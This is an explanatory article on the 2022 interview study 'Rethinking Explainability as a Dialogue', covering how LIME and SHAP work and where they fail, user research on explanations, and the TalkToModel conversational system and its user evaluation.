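# "Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue": the 2022 interviews with practitioners and the conversational explanation systems that followed

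## Feature-attribution plots and the people who use them

In February 2022 Himabindu Lakkaraju, Dylan Slack, Yuxin Chen, Chenhao Tan and Sameer Singh published *Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue*, a study based on interviews with 26 doctors and policy researchers who used explanations of machine learning models in their work. Nearly all of them wanted to ask a model questions and follow-ups in ordinary language instead of reading a single fixed explanation. Some of the authors then built such a system, and later experiments have tested whether conversation helps people understand a model or make good decisions with it.

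The tools the interviewees complained about produced post-hoc explanations, which a separate method generates to account for a trained model's predictions. Some models, such as a short list of if-then rules, don't need this because anyone can read them and see why they gave an answer. A neural network or a large collection of decision trees combines its inputs in too many ways for that. Because the explanation method is separate, developers can keep whatever model predicts best. The most familiar kind of post-hoc explanation is feature attribution, which scores each input feature by how much it pushed a prediction up or down.

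Suppose a model estimates a patient's risk of diabetes from a few measurements, including blood glucose and body mass index (BMI). It returns 0.70 for one patient, and the doctor wants to know why.

### Two ways to score a prediction

One answer comes from LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (This is the same Singh who later worked on the interviews.) LIME needs no access to the inside of the model, only the ability to send it inputs and read off the outputs. It works in five steps:

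1. Make many altered copies of the patient's record, with some of the values changed at random.
2. Run the model on every copy and note the risk it returns.
3. Give each copy a weight according to how close it is to the real patient.
4. Fit a simple linear formula to the weighted results, using only a few features.
5. Read the coefficients of that formula as the attributions.

In symbols, step 4 is to find the formula *g* that minimizes the sum of π(*z*) × [*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*)]², where *f* is the model, *z* runs over the altered copies and π(*z*) is the closeness weight. The assumption is that even a very curved surface looks flat from close up. In a medical illustration from Ribeiro and colleagues, a model predicts flu, and LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. Another of their examples shows why explanations are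 useful. A classifier that told posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject.

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, starts from the average prediction instead. It divides the difference between that average and this patient's prediction among the features using Shapley values, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint payoff among the players who earned it.

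In an invented example with only two features, the average prediction is 0.30. The expected prediction is 0.50 given the patient's glucose alone, 0.40 given BMI alone, and 0.70 given both. Together the two features raise the prediction by 0.40, but how much of that each one adds depends on which comes first. SHAP averages each feature's contribution over the possible orders.

| Order | Glucose adds | BMI adds |
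|---|---|---|
| Glucose first, then BMI | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| BMI first, then glucose | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Average (the SHAP value) | 0.25 | 0.15 |

The two scores sum to exactly 0.40. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. They showed that Shapley values are the only additive scores that have this property, give a missing feature a score of zero, and never lower a feature's score when the model changes to give that feature a larger effect.

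Eight features can be ordered in 40,320 ways, so software often estimates the scores from a sample of those orders. Most models also cannot run on a record with blanks, so the software fills them with values from other patients, usually treating the features as independent. SHAP therefore runs the model on records of patients who do not exist, as LIME does.

### What a doctor can read from the plot

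The result usually appears as a bar chart, here with a bar of +0.25 for glucose and a shorter one of +0.15 for BMI. A doctor can see that the model puts this patient well above average and that glucose accounts for most of the difference. The chart is also useful for spotting problems in the training data, such as when the longest bar belongs to the patient's ID number. Ribeiro and colleagues cite a case in which ID numbers correlated heavily with the outcome.

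Clinicians tend to like these charts. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, a study with cardiovascular healthcare professionals, participants praised the bars and colours for giving a quick overview. Several found the axis labels and units unclear until someone explained them, and one said, "I don't know what a SHAP value is." Others asked for normal ranges on the chart.

But the chart doesn't show how accurately the scores describe the model, or whether the same reasons hold for similar patients, since the scores apply only to this patient. A feature with a high score influenced the model but doesn't necessarily cause the disease. *Cardiotoxicity of Anthracyclines and HER2‐Targeted Therapies*, a medical review, gives this caution about SHAP.

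The doctor may also want to know what would change the result. A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would change the model's prediction, such as "with glucose at 120 instead of 165, the model would have predicted low risk." The 0.25 bar for glucose doesn't show how much a normal reading would lower the risk. In this invented example, removing the glucose value lowers the prediction by 0.30, from 0.70 to 0.40, because part of glucose's effect arises only in combination with this patient's BMI, and SHAP splits that part between the two bars. The prediction for a particular lower glucose reading would be different again, and the chart doesn't show it.

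### How well the scores match the model

An explanation's faithfulness is how well it matches what the model actually relies on, regardless of how sensible it sounds. A chart that gives high glucose as the reason for a diabetes prediction would look plausible even if the model were really relying on the patient's postcode. Ribeiro and colleagues asked only for local faithfulness, meaning that the explanation should match the model's behaviour near the case being explained, because an explanation that was faithful everywhere would usually have to be the model itself. They conceded that a faithful linear explanation may not exist if the model is highly non-linear even close to that case.

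An explanation that changes a lot when the input and prediction barely change is a warning sign. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, measured this sensitivity by searching near each input for the largest ratio of change in the explanation to change in the input. LIME and SHAP were stable on a simple linear classifier. On a small neural network, their scores varied considerably between neighbouring points, and the two methods often contradicted each other. Adding a little noise to images of handwritten digits barely changed the predicted probability but dramatically changed some explanations, including LIME's.

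The explanation method may not be at fault in such cases. The model itself can be erratic, and a faithful account of it should then be erratic too. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola raise this objection themselves and answer that it depends on the purpose: someone debugging the model may want every quirk, while someone trying to learn about the disease needs the stable part. This answer is little help to a doctor who has two near-identical patients with the same risk score and different lists of reasons.

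LIME draws fresh random copies of the input each time it runs, so its explanation can change even when the model and the input stay the same. *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024) describes it as unstable by design for this reason. Two runs on one case can give coefficients that differ in size or even in sign, so BMI could count towards diabetes in one run and against it in the next. Ribeiro and colleagues, who developed LIME, had thought it fairly robust to sampling noise. Drawing more copies should help, but users have to know about the problem before they can decide to use the extra computation.

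Different methods also give different explanations of the same prediction. Some disagreement is expected because a LIME coefficient is roughly a local slope, while a SHAP value is a share of the distance from the average, so the two can differ without either being wrong. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84% of the data scientists interviewed had run into such conflicts in their daily work. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) points out that they have little evidence for deciding which explanation to trust, if any, and proposes training models so that the explanation methods agree more. That would spare users some confusion, but it would not guarantee faithful explanations, since two methods can agree and both be wrong.

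In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2019, presented at a conference in February 2020), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues built models that decided real cases purely by race or gender, while LIME and SHAP attributed the decisions to harmless features. They used data on criminal reoffending, crime in US communities and credit applicants in Germany. Both methods test a model on artificial records that do not look much like real ones, so a model can be built to recognise those records and treat them differently. Because this has to be done deliberately, the result does not show that LIME and SHAP misreport ordinary models in this way. But a regulator cannot treat a chart that shows only harmless features as proof that a model is fair. Work on a defence was still under way in 2025, with *SHLIME*.

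Lakkaraju, Slack and Singh had all co-developed the 2020 attack, so they came to the interviews knowing the faults of these methods well. "Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue" lists instability, results that vary between runs and a shortage of quality measures as problems that any dialogue system would inherit.

### Earlier research on users

Researchers had asked people what they want from explanations before 2022. For *Questioning the AI*, Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) interviewed 20 designers and user-experience specialists at IBM. They first listed questions that existing explanation methods could answer, along with basic questions about a model's data, output and performance. They then showed the designers these questions on cards and asked which ones their users raised. The result was a question bank with nine main categories. In *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI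 User Experiences*, Liao, Pribić and colleagues (2021) matched the categories to methods. The table applies them to the diabetes model.

| Category | A question about the diabetes model | What can answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Which patients did it learn from? | Documentation of the data |
| Output | What should I do with a score of 0.70? | Documentation of the system |
| Performance | How often is it wrong? | Accuracy and uncertainty figures |
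| How | What does it go by in general? | Overall feature importance, rules |
| Why | Why 0.70 for this patient? | LIME, SHAP, similar cases |
| Why not | Why isn't this patient low risk? | Contrastive explanations |
| What if | What if BMI were lower? | Plots of the prediction against one feature |
| How to be that | What would make this patient low risk? | Counterfactual explanations |
| How to still be this | What could change and leave the result as it is? | Rules that guarantee the prediction |

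LIME and SHAP belong to only one of the nine rows, the one for "why" questions, which the designers ranked near the top. But one designer, who worked on a tool for managing sales inventory, complained that she couldn't follow up on an explanation. LIME might report that a pair of trousers would not sell because of its boot cut, and she would want to know, "would it be different if it was a skinny cut?" LIME could not answer because it gives a single static explanation, and users can't ask it anything further. Liao and colleagues collected 170 user questions, and 46 fell outside their original categories, including follow-ups about why the model used a certain feature and requests to explain a term. They concluded that explanations should be interactive, and they cited earlier researchers who had explicitly argued for conversation.

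Some of the evidence from Liao and colleagues does not support this. The designers they interviewed could recall only three "what if" and "how to be" questions from users, and did not rank that group high. Liao and colleagues suspected that people seldom ask for something few products offer. That may be right, but the interviews could not settle it because they relied on designers at a single company to speak for users, a limitation the paper acknowledges.

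In *Interpreting Interpretability*, also from 2020, Kaur, Nori and colleagues observed 11 data scientists at a large technology company as they worked with a dataset on incomes and a trained model. Each participant used either SHAP or a type of model simple enough to plot directly. The researchers had built six common problems into the exercise. In one, they changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, which made the predictions jump at that age. Only four participants noticed this problem. On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems but rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One SHAP user reasoned that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right."

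In a follow-up survey of 197 data scientists, Kaur and colleagues showed about half the participants charts with the feature names rearranged, so that the least important features appeared as the most important. These participants had less confidence in the model than the others did, but they rated it about as ready for deployment, and few people in either group voiced any suspicion. The survey showed fixed images and did not let anyone explore the data, so it may understate what a careful user would catch. Still, the participants had machine learning experience and access to a tutorial, and few of them could accurately describe what the charts showed.

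By 2022 there was evidence from designers and data scientists. Lakkaraju and colleagues noted that few researchers had asked domain experts who work with explanations, such as doctors and policy specialists, whether the existing ones satisfied them and what they would like instead. Liao and colleagues had already done some of this work for a project with a large hospital, collecting 54 questions from nine doctors and research nurses about a model that would predict events such as unplanned hospital admissions. One participant wanted to know what adjustment she could make to a patient's care, and what had happened to other patients with the same risk profile. But the hospital's system was still in development, so the nine had to imagine using it. By contrast, the people Lakkaraju and colleagues interviewed had all used LIME, SHAP or similar methods in their own work, most of them for more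 than a year.

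## The 2022 interviews with 26 practitioners

Lakkaraju and colleagues interviewed each of the 26 practitioners for 30 minutes. The interviews were semi-structured, so the interviewer had a set of questions but could vary them and follow up on answers. Fourteen interviewees were both doctors and medical researchers, and the other 12 were policy researchers who studied models for financial decisions.

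Most of the practitioners did not know how the explanation methods they used worked. Eleven understood the technical details of LIME, and nobody understood those of any other method, including SHAP. They looked at the five to eight features with the highest scores, checked whether each one pushed the prediction up or down, and noted the order. Someone reading the diabetes chart this way would conclude that glucose ranks first, BMI ranks second, and both raise the risk.

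Data scientists read the charts in much the same way. Lakkaraju and another group of coauthors interviewed 25 of them for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, which appeared in the same month. The data scientists typically looked at the top 5 to 10 features. Nineteen paid attention to the signs and 18 to the order. Almost all thought it pointless to compare the numbers from different methods. But the signs and the order can also differ between methods. One data scientist had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another, a conflict that nobody could notice from one chart alone.

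### What they liked, disliked and wanted

The interviewees praised the tools they had on four main points, raised by 26, 21, 19 and 18 people. Their complaints were even more widely shared. The table lists these complaints alongside what the interviewees required of a system they could talk to.

| Topic | Answer | People (of 26) |
|---|---|---|
| Disliked in current explanations | No conversation | 25 |
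| | No follow-up questions | 24 |
| | No measure of the explanation's accuracy | 24 |
| | No custom questions | 23 |
| | Weak explanations for subgroups | 21 |
| Required of a dialogue system | No commands to learn | 24 |
| | A stated accuracy for its explanations | 24 |
| | Memory of the earlier conversation | 23 |
| | Replies in real time | 21 |
| | The system picks the explanation method | 17 |

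Apparently 24 of the 26 practitioners brought up dialogue on their own, and the interviewers asked the other two about it directly. If one of those two agreed, that would explain the total of 25 in the first row. The 24 unprompted mentions are better evidence of a wish for dialogue than a "yes" to a direct question.

An invented conversation in the paper illustrates several of the complaints. A user asks why a model rates women over 65 as high-risk for lung cancer. The system selects those patients, works out which features mattered most for them and summarises the result. The user is surprised that living in a city is one of the features, and the system offers further support for the claim. LIME and SHAP explain one patient's prediction at a time, so a user with a question about a group has to combine many explanations or find another method. Lakkaraju had already worked on this problem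 with Kamar and colleagues in *Faithful and Customizable Explanations of Black Box Models* (2019). Their MUSE method describes a model with short sets of rules, each covering a clearly defined region of the data.

Several rows of the table overlap, because anyone who wants a conversation will almost certainly want follow-up questions, and probably the freedom to ask their own. The figures of 25, 24 and 23 are therefore closer to one finding than to three. The requirements have a similar problem, because they describe a dialogue system that had already come up in the interviews.

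The least popular requirement was that the system should choose the explanation method, although 17 of the 26 practitioners still wanted it. Someone who doesn't know how SHAP works would understandably rather not choose. But the choice affects the answer, and a system that picks one method without telling the user will also hide any disagreement with the others. Lakkaraju and colleagues leave this decision to the system's designer and call it difficult, since LIME is often faster while SHAP has more robust software.

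### The demand for accuracy measures

As many people complained about the missing accuracy measure as about the missing follow-up questions, and the accuracy measure is the only item that appears almost word for word in both halves of the table. The paper's title and abstract are about dialogue, and the abstract doesn't mention accuracy, although the demand for an accuracy measure was practically as common.

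The two demands are also separate, so conversation alone would leave 24 of the 26 practitioners without something they asked for. A developer could print an accuracy figure beside a static bar chart, and a chatbot could discuss at length an explanation that misdescribes the model. Lakkaraju and colleagues concede that uncertainty is hard to convey in words and suggest that a dialogue system show it in plots.

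Obtaining the figure is the harder problem. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* reviews ways to test an explanation's faithfulness. One is to compare the explanation with the true importance of each feature, but nobody knows the true importance for a complex model in real use. Another is to retrain the model with and without the features that the explanation ranks highest and see how much performance drops, but a doctor who uses a hospital's model usually cannot retrain it. Slack, Lakkaraju and Singh had helped develop versions of LIME and SHAP that attach a confidence value to each score, but Lakkaraju and colleagues thought that other kinds of explanation still needed a great deal of work.

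Without such a measure, even trained users often rely on intuition or personal rules of thumb. In a second part of *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, 25 people from universities and companies saw pairs of conflicting explanations and said which they would rely on. About a third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or how recently it was published, and another third concerned which explanation matched their intuition. Relying on intuition is risky because one purpose of an explanation is to reveal when a model relies on something unexpected. Of the fourteen participants who had met such conflicts in their own work, seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve the conflict, and two suggested measuring which explanation was more faithful.

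### "Another colleague"

The interviewees wanted to treat a model as "another colleague", as Lakkaraju and colleagues put it in their abstract. A doctor who doubts a colleague's diagnosis can ask for the reasons, object, and ask again, and will trust the diagnosis more or less depending on the answers. The authors describe such a model as "an entity that can be asked, in natural language terms, for a decision" and a justification, and they call a model accountable if people can question it in this way.

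That accountability is limited, because a model, unlike a human colleague, is not held responsible for its mistakes. A colleague can also at least try to recall how they reached a diagnosis, whereas a post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method that works from outside the model. A conversational system presents this second-hand account in the first person, or close to it, so a user could easily forget that it came from a separate method.

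Colleagues don't always settle disagreements by talking, either. For *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?*, Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues (2026) followed a Norwegian team for 18 months. The team was building an application, with explanations for clinicians, around a finished model that predicts an infant's risk of cerebral palsy from a three-minute video. The researchers watched three clinicians disagree about a child. One replayed a ten-second clip several times, pointing at the screen and making suggestive noises, until the other two saw what she saw, without anyone spelling out the reasons.

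The team then built a graph of the predicted risk in each five-second window, so that clinicians could go back to the parts of the video where the model predicted a high risk. One clinician said, "Now I can compare what I see with what the model sees." For one infant, the model predicted a risk of 76%, while the clinicians thought the risk was low. The graph prompted one of them to rewatch the video and assess the child's movements further. The clinicians still saw no clear signs of cerebral palsy, but they decided to watch the child more closely.

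This closely resembles how someone might treat a colleague's opinion, but it involved no dialogue with the model. The study covered only nine infants and did not establish whether the clinicians' trust was justified. Still, it suggests that practitioners who want a colleague may want to check the model's judgement against their own, and that conversation is one of several ways to do so.

### From the answers to five principles

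Lakkaraju and colleagues drew up five principles for designers of interactive explanations. Some follow directly from the counts, and others rest partly on the authors' judgement.

1. The system should understand many kinds of question and match each one to a suitable explanation. This comes from the interviews, where 23 people missed being able to ask custom questions and 17 wanted the system to choose the method.
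2. Users should be able to understand the replies, and the conversation should flow naturally. The wish for conversation supports the second half. None of the counted requirements mentions replies that are easy to understand, although it is a sensible thing to add for people who mostly didn't know how the methods worked.
3. The system should state how confident or accurate an explanation is. This is the demand of 24 people, almost unchanged.
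4. The system should spare users from writing code and should not cause more trouble than it saves. The first part matches the 24 who wanted no commands to learn. The second is an engineering concern of the authors, who point out that a system may misread a question or run the wrong explanation.
5. The system should take the earlier conversation into account, as 23 people wanted. The authors extend this to datasets and other material from the session.

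"Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue" does not include speed among its principles, although 21 practitioners asked for real-time replies. It later treats speed as a technical problem, because LIME and SHAP are slow. It also has no separate principle for subgroup explanations, which drew 21 complaints as well.

"Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue" then argues that dialogue in ordinary language satisfies all five principles. This is the weakest step in the argument. It is convincing for custom questions and for memory, since people are used to referring back to what they said a minute ago. It is much less convincing for accuracy, for the reasons above, and a good screen with menus also lets people avoid writing code. The paper acknowledges that questions in conversation are often vague, and that taking turns makes it awkward to pursue several lines of inquiry at once. An expert who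 wants to compare four patients may be better off seeing them side by side.

The interviews are stronger evidence that practitioners want interactive explanations than that they want conversational ones, which are a narrower category. *ReasonX* (2026) cites them as evidence that practitioners prefer interactive explanations to static ones, and then presents a tool in which users refine an explanation by adding and removing constraints. This is a fair use of the interviews, because such a tool addresses the complaint about follow-up questions without a conversation.

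### Gaps in the method

To judge an interview study, readers need to know how the researchers recruited people, what they asked and how they analysed the answers. A common checklist, *Consolidated criteria for reporting qualitative research (COREQ)* (Tong, Sainsbury and Craig, 2007), has 32 items of this kind. Lakkaraju and colleagues report the number of interviewees, the length of the interviews and the interviewees' experience with explanations. They do not explain how they recruited the 26 practitioners, reproduce a full interview guide, or describe how they sorted the answers into the categories they counted.

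Recruitment matters most, because people who know a researcher may also know what the researcher hopes to hear. One interviewee referred to MUSE, a method Lakkaraju had co-developed that is far less well known than LIME or SHAP. The interviewee may simply have read about it, but the reference raises the possibility that some of the 26 came from the researchers' own circle. COREQ covers this with items on any earlier relationship and on what participants knew about the interviewer's goals.

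Without the interview guide, it is hard to tell how spontaneous the 24 mentions of dialogue were. An open question such as "What would you change about explanations?" would produce very different evidence from a direct one such as "Would you like to be able to ask the model questions?" It is also unclear how the researchers coded the answers, though this matters less. If a doctor said, "I'd like to ask it why," they could have counted that under conversation, follow-up questions, custom questions or all three.

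The interviews may have been done well even though the paper reports them incompletely. It appeared at a workshop of NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, and gives much of its space to the design of future systems. The counts are also so lopsided that small errors would hardly matter. If the researchers had wrongly included five of the 24 practitioners who wanted dialogue, 19 of the 26 would remain. The wish for dialogue was also shared across professions. The 26 were 12 policy researchers and 14 doctors, so the 24 must include at least 10 of the first group and 12 of the second.

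The findings may not extend beyond the 26 people interviewed. If they had been a random sample of all such practitioners, a count of 24 would be compatible with a true share of about 76% to 98%, and a count of 17 with a share of about 46% to 81%. They were not known to be a random sample, so even these wide ranges understate the uncertainty. Everyone interviewed already used explanations, which excludes people who had tried them and given up, or who had seen no point in using them. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites the study for the views of "non-experts", which is accurate for machine learning but could suggest that the interviewees were new to explanations. Patients and loan applicants, who are subject to a model's decisions, may want something quite different from what these practitioners wanted.

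### Judging a system that did not exist

None of the interviewees had a conversational explanation system to try. They compared tools whose faults they knew from their own work with a system they had to imagine, so they would have considered problems such as misunderstood questions or 40-second waits only if they thought of them.

People also tend to favour what they think the interviewer has made. Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2012), in *"Yours is better!" Participant Response Bias in HCI*, measured this in 450 interviews in Bangalore. Participants were about 2.5 times as likely to prefer a technology if they believed the interviewer had developed it, even when the alternative was identical. People also tend to favour what they are told is new. Ma, Hiniker and Wobbrock (2026), in *Quantifying the Novelty Bias when Evaluating Interactive Prototypes*, gave 48 people pairs of mice, keyboards,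 search engines and chatbots. The two items in each pair worked identically but had different colours and fonts, and one was labelled "old" and the other "new". Up to 77% of people preferred the "new" one.

Neither experiment shows how large the bias was in the 2022 interviews, where there was no product to compare and most people seem to have raised dialogue themselves. The bias is a greater concern for the two people whom the interviewers asked about dialogue directly, and for the list of requirements. People who have used real systems can give more qualified answers. In *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare*, Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla (2026) let five people with healthcare backgrounds try both a chat assistant and an explanation dashboard, a point-and-click screen that gathers several explanation methods for one model. The three who gave interviews wanted the two tools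 combined.

A more basic doubt is whether people can say what explanations they need before they have used a system. The Norwegian team asked its clinicians what explanations would make them trust the model, and they couldn't say, even when shown mock-ups. They made useful requests only after seeing predictions for real infants. Sporsem and colleagues conclude that developers should build early versions and watch people use them. Those clinicians were unfamiliar with AI, however, while most of the 2022 interviewees had used explanations for more than a year and could say from experience what was missing. The interviews are therefore good evidence about the faults of static explanations, but weaker evidence about how to fix them.

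### Wanting an explanation and benefiting from it

The 26 interviewees described what they would like. The interviews did not test whether a conversation would help them understand a model or make better decisions, and people are not always good judges of that. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) reviews research on this question, including a finding that users can prefer and trust one decision-support tool but perform worse with it than with another.

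Satisfaction can be a poor guide to whether an explanation is useful. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) compared explanations that people could act on with "placebic" ones, which look like explanations but give no information. Users' satisfaction didn't depend on which type they received or on how well they performed. If the same holds for doctors, a fluent chat answer could please them whether or not it contained any information about the model.

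People can also benefit from the explanations they prefer. In *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (2025), 30 participants preferred explanations in ordinary language to feature-importance maps and decision trees, and they performed better with language than with the maps. But they made more mistakes in a row with language than with the decision trees, which they liked least.

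## TalkToModel and the systems that followed the interviews

After setting out their five principles, Lakkaraju and colleagues sketched a system that practitioners could talk to. It has four modules:

1. A language module works out what the user is asking. It could use two language models, one to select the patients or loan applicants in question and one to choose an explanation from a fixed list.
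2. An explanation module runs the chosen method on those cases.
3. A response module turns the result into text and charts, perhaps with a language model trained to stick to the facts.
4. A graphical interface lets the user type questions and read the replies.

The authors expected several difficulties. People phrase the same request in many ways, and doctors use different terms from loan officers. Some questions are so vague that the system would have to ask what the user meant. A language model writing freely can produce wrong or offensive text, while scripted replies take a lot of work to prepare and are less flexible. Explanations from LIME and SHAP would still be unstable when used in a conversation. Both methods are also slow, so the authors suggested computing explanations in the background and storing them.

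Slack, Lakkaraju and Singh then built TalkToModel with Satyapriya Krishna, who had not worked on the interview paper. Slack, Krishna and colleagues (2022) described how the system works and tested it with users in *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel*. On the project's web page, *TalkToModel*, Slack, Krishna and colleagues (2023) credit the interview paper with helping to inspire the system.

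Singh drew the same connection in December 2023, in a talk at a workshop called XAI in Action. The abstract, *Explanations*, on the NeurIPS site, presents TalkToModel as a response to the experts' complaints that explanations were static and inflexible. It describes the interviews as a survey of why domain experts "do not use explanation techniques", but the paper reports that all 26 experts had used methods such as LIME and SHAP in their work. The paper is probably right, since it gives details of their experience. The difference matters because people may avoid explanations for reasons quite different from the frustrations of those who use them.

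### One question, step by step

TalkToModel works with classifiers trained on tables of data, such as patient records that list the same features for every patient. Its main demonstration uses a diabetes model with eight features. A user could ask, for example, "How important is BMI for people over 30?"

A language model called T5 first translates the question into a command in a small formal language, roughly "filter age greater than 30 and important bmi". The first half selects the patients, and the second asks where BMI ranks among the features. The language has two dozen operations, including ones that change a feature's value, find counterfactual explanations and summarise the model's mistakes. It can express 30 of the 31 core questions that Slack and colleagues took from Liao and colleagues' question bank, although T5 still has to translate them correctly.

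T5 has to learn this language from examples, but nobody has thousands of real questions about each new dataset, so the developers wrote 687 templates. Each template pairs a question with its command and leaves blanks for details such as a feature or a number. Software fills the blanks from the dataset, typically producing 20,000 to 40,000 pairs for fine-tuning.

T5 writes the command piece by piece, and the software gives a probability of zero to any piece that would break the rules of the language. For example, a filter can only name a feature in the dataset, and a number for a numeric feature has to come from the user's question. The command is therefore always valid, but it may not match what the user asked. T5 could still select people under 30 when the user asked about a different group, and the user would get a fluent answer to the wrong question. The replies restate the group they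 describe, so an attentive user could catch that particular mistake.

The software then runs the command and puts the result into a prewritten template. In a sample conversation from Slack and colleagues, the reply gives BMI an average rank of 2.86 out of 8 for patients over 30 and calls it "highly important". Using templates was cautious, because a language model writing the reply could have made up a finding.

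The system stores the filters and operations from earlier turns so that it can handle follow-up questions. In the sample conversation, the user next asks which two features are mostly more important than BMI "for these people". T5 can translate "these people" into an instruction to reuse the previous filter, so the software selects the patients over 30 again. The original design would have given the language models a limited part of the earlier conversation, which is less predictable than looking up a stored filter.

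The reply names glucose and the diabetes pedigree function as the two most important features. This answers the question only because BMI ranks about third. If BMI had ranked first, a list of the top two would have included it. The language has no operation for "more important than BMI".

### Choosing the most faithful explanation

BMI's rank also depends on the explanation method. By default, TalkToModel computes one explanation with SHAP and four with LIME, then uses the one with the highest faithfulness score. The four LIME explanations differ in how quickly the weight given to an altered copy of the patient's data falls as the copy becomes less similar to the original. Krishna, who was also the first author of *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, designed and implemented this procedure.

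The idea is that small random changes to a feature should move the prediction more if the model relies heavily on that feature. For a patient's record *x* and a set of features *S*, the software calculates

Fudge(*S*) = (1/*N*) × Σ |*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* with random noise added to *S*)|

This is the average change in the model's prediction *f* over *N* = 10,000 random changes to those features. The score for an explanation is

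Faith = Fudge(top 1) + Fudge(top 2) + … + Fudge(top *K*)

where "top 2" means the two features that the explanation ranks highest, regardless of sign. *K* is half the number of features, so it would be 4 for the diabetes model.

In an invented example with *K* = 2, changing glucose moves the prediction by 0.06 on average, changing BMI by 0.02, and changing both by 0.07.

| Explanation | Top feature changed | Top two changed | Score |
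|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks glucose first | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Ranks BMI first | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.09 |

The system would use the explanation that ranks glucose first. When scores differ by less than 0.01, it chooses the explanation that changes less when the input changes slightly.

The score doesn't depend on whether a feature raised or lowered the prediction. An explanation could have every sign backwards and score just as well, although 21 of the 26 interviewees said they looked at the signs. The score also measures how sensitive the prediction is to small changes in this patient's features, which SHAP values aren't designed to measure, so SHAP could score worse than another method even if its values are correct.

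Slack and colleagues checked the procedure with two measures from OpenXAI, a framework for evaluating explanations. On the diabetes data, changing the half of the features that the chosen explanations ranked highest moved the prediction by 0.107 on average, compared with 0.083 for SHAP alone and at most 0.072 for LIME. This result is less impressive than it looks because the measure is very similar to the score that the procedure maximises. It still suggests that the best method varies from case to case, so always using LIME or always using SHAP would sometimes give a worse explanation.

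### Translating real questions

To test the translation step, the researchers wrote 50 questions for each of three datasets and paid online workers to reword them. After removing poor rewordings, they had about 150 to 200 questions per dataset. The largest T5 model produced exactly the right command for 63.5% of the questions about credit in Germany, 66.4% of those about criminal reoffending and 76.8% of those about diabetes.

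Exact matching may count some harmless differences as errors. But accuracy was much lower on questions that combined operations in ways the training examples had not covered: 44.6% for credit, 24.1% for reoffending and 51.2% for diabetes. This is a serious weakness because being able to ask unusual questions is a major reason to want a conversation instead of a menu.

### The comparison with a dashboard

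Slack and colleagues also compared TalkToModel with explainerdashboard, a popular open-source explanation dashboard. They recruited 45 healthcare workers, including doctors, pharmacists and medical scribes, and 13 machine learning professionals. After a tutorial on both tools, each person answered ten multiple-choice questions about a diabetes model, five with each tool. The researchers randomised the order of the tools and the questions.

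One question asked whether glucose was more important than age for a certain patient's prediction, and another asked for a patient's predicted probability of diabetes if their BMI fell by five. Participants could also choose "could not determine", which counted as not completing the question.

| Result | Dashboard | TalkToModel |
|---|---|---|
| Healthcare workers: questions completed | 74.7% | 86.2% |
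| Healthcare workers: accuracy on completed questions | 66.1% | 91.8% |
| Machine learning professionals: questions completed | 73.8% | 93.9% |
| Machine learning professionals: accuracy on completed questions | 62.5% | 100% |
| Median time per question | 158.8 seconds | 76.3 seconds |

If uncompleted questions count as failures, the healthcare workers got about 79% right with TalkToModel and 49% with the dashboard. The professionals got about 94% right with TalkToModel and 46% with the dashboard, which suggests that inexperience with machine learning was not the main problem with the dashboard.

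Much of the difficulty with the dashboard seems to have been finding the right screen. Two questions about the most important features for a single patient accounted for 47.4% of the healthcare workers' mistakes with it and 44.4% of the professionals'. To answer them, participants had to open the right tab, select the patient and rank the features, whereas with TalkToModel they could type the question.

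The test also suited TalkToModel because its questions were precise and corresponded closely to the system's commands, so participants could type them in almost as written. This may be why the system resolved all but six of more than 1,000 messages, even though it did much worse on the reworded questions. A doctor who started with a vague worry about a patient would probably have a harder time.

Most participants preferred TalkToModel to the dashboard. Among the healthcare workers, 82.2% found it easier to use and 73.3% said they would be more likely to use it. Of the 13 professionals, 84.6% found it easier, but only seven (53.8%) said they would be more likely to use it. One wrote, "I would almost always rather look at the data myself". The professionals reported similar confidence with both tools while answering the questions, even though they were far more accurate with TalkToModel.

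The experiment is good evidence that TalkToModel helps people find facts about a model. It did not test whether the system helps them make better decisions, because nobody in the study diagnosed a patient or chose whether to follow a prediction. Some of the facts are also only as accurate as the explanations they come from. A "correct" answer about the importance of glucose, for example, means only that the participant found what the tool reported. Slack and colleagues warn that making models easier to question could give people without technical expertise a false sense of trust.

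The participants also differed from the interviewees whose complaints had inspired the system. Of the 45 healthcare workers, 43 had no experience with machine learning or had only read about it online, while all 26 interviewees already used explanations in their work. The 13 professionals knew machine learning, but the researchers did not recruit them as experts in medicine or policy. The study therefore does not show whether a doctor who regularly reads SHAP charts would do better with TalkToModel.

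### What the interviewees had asked for

TalkToModel meets four of the interviewees' five requirements, at least in its basic design. Users don't have to learn commands, and the system remembers earlier filters and operations. It also chooses the explanation method unless the user names one. Replies typically take less than two seconds because the system computes many explanations in advance, a step that took about five minutes on a developer's laptop.

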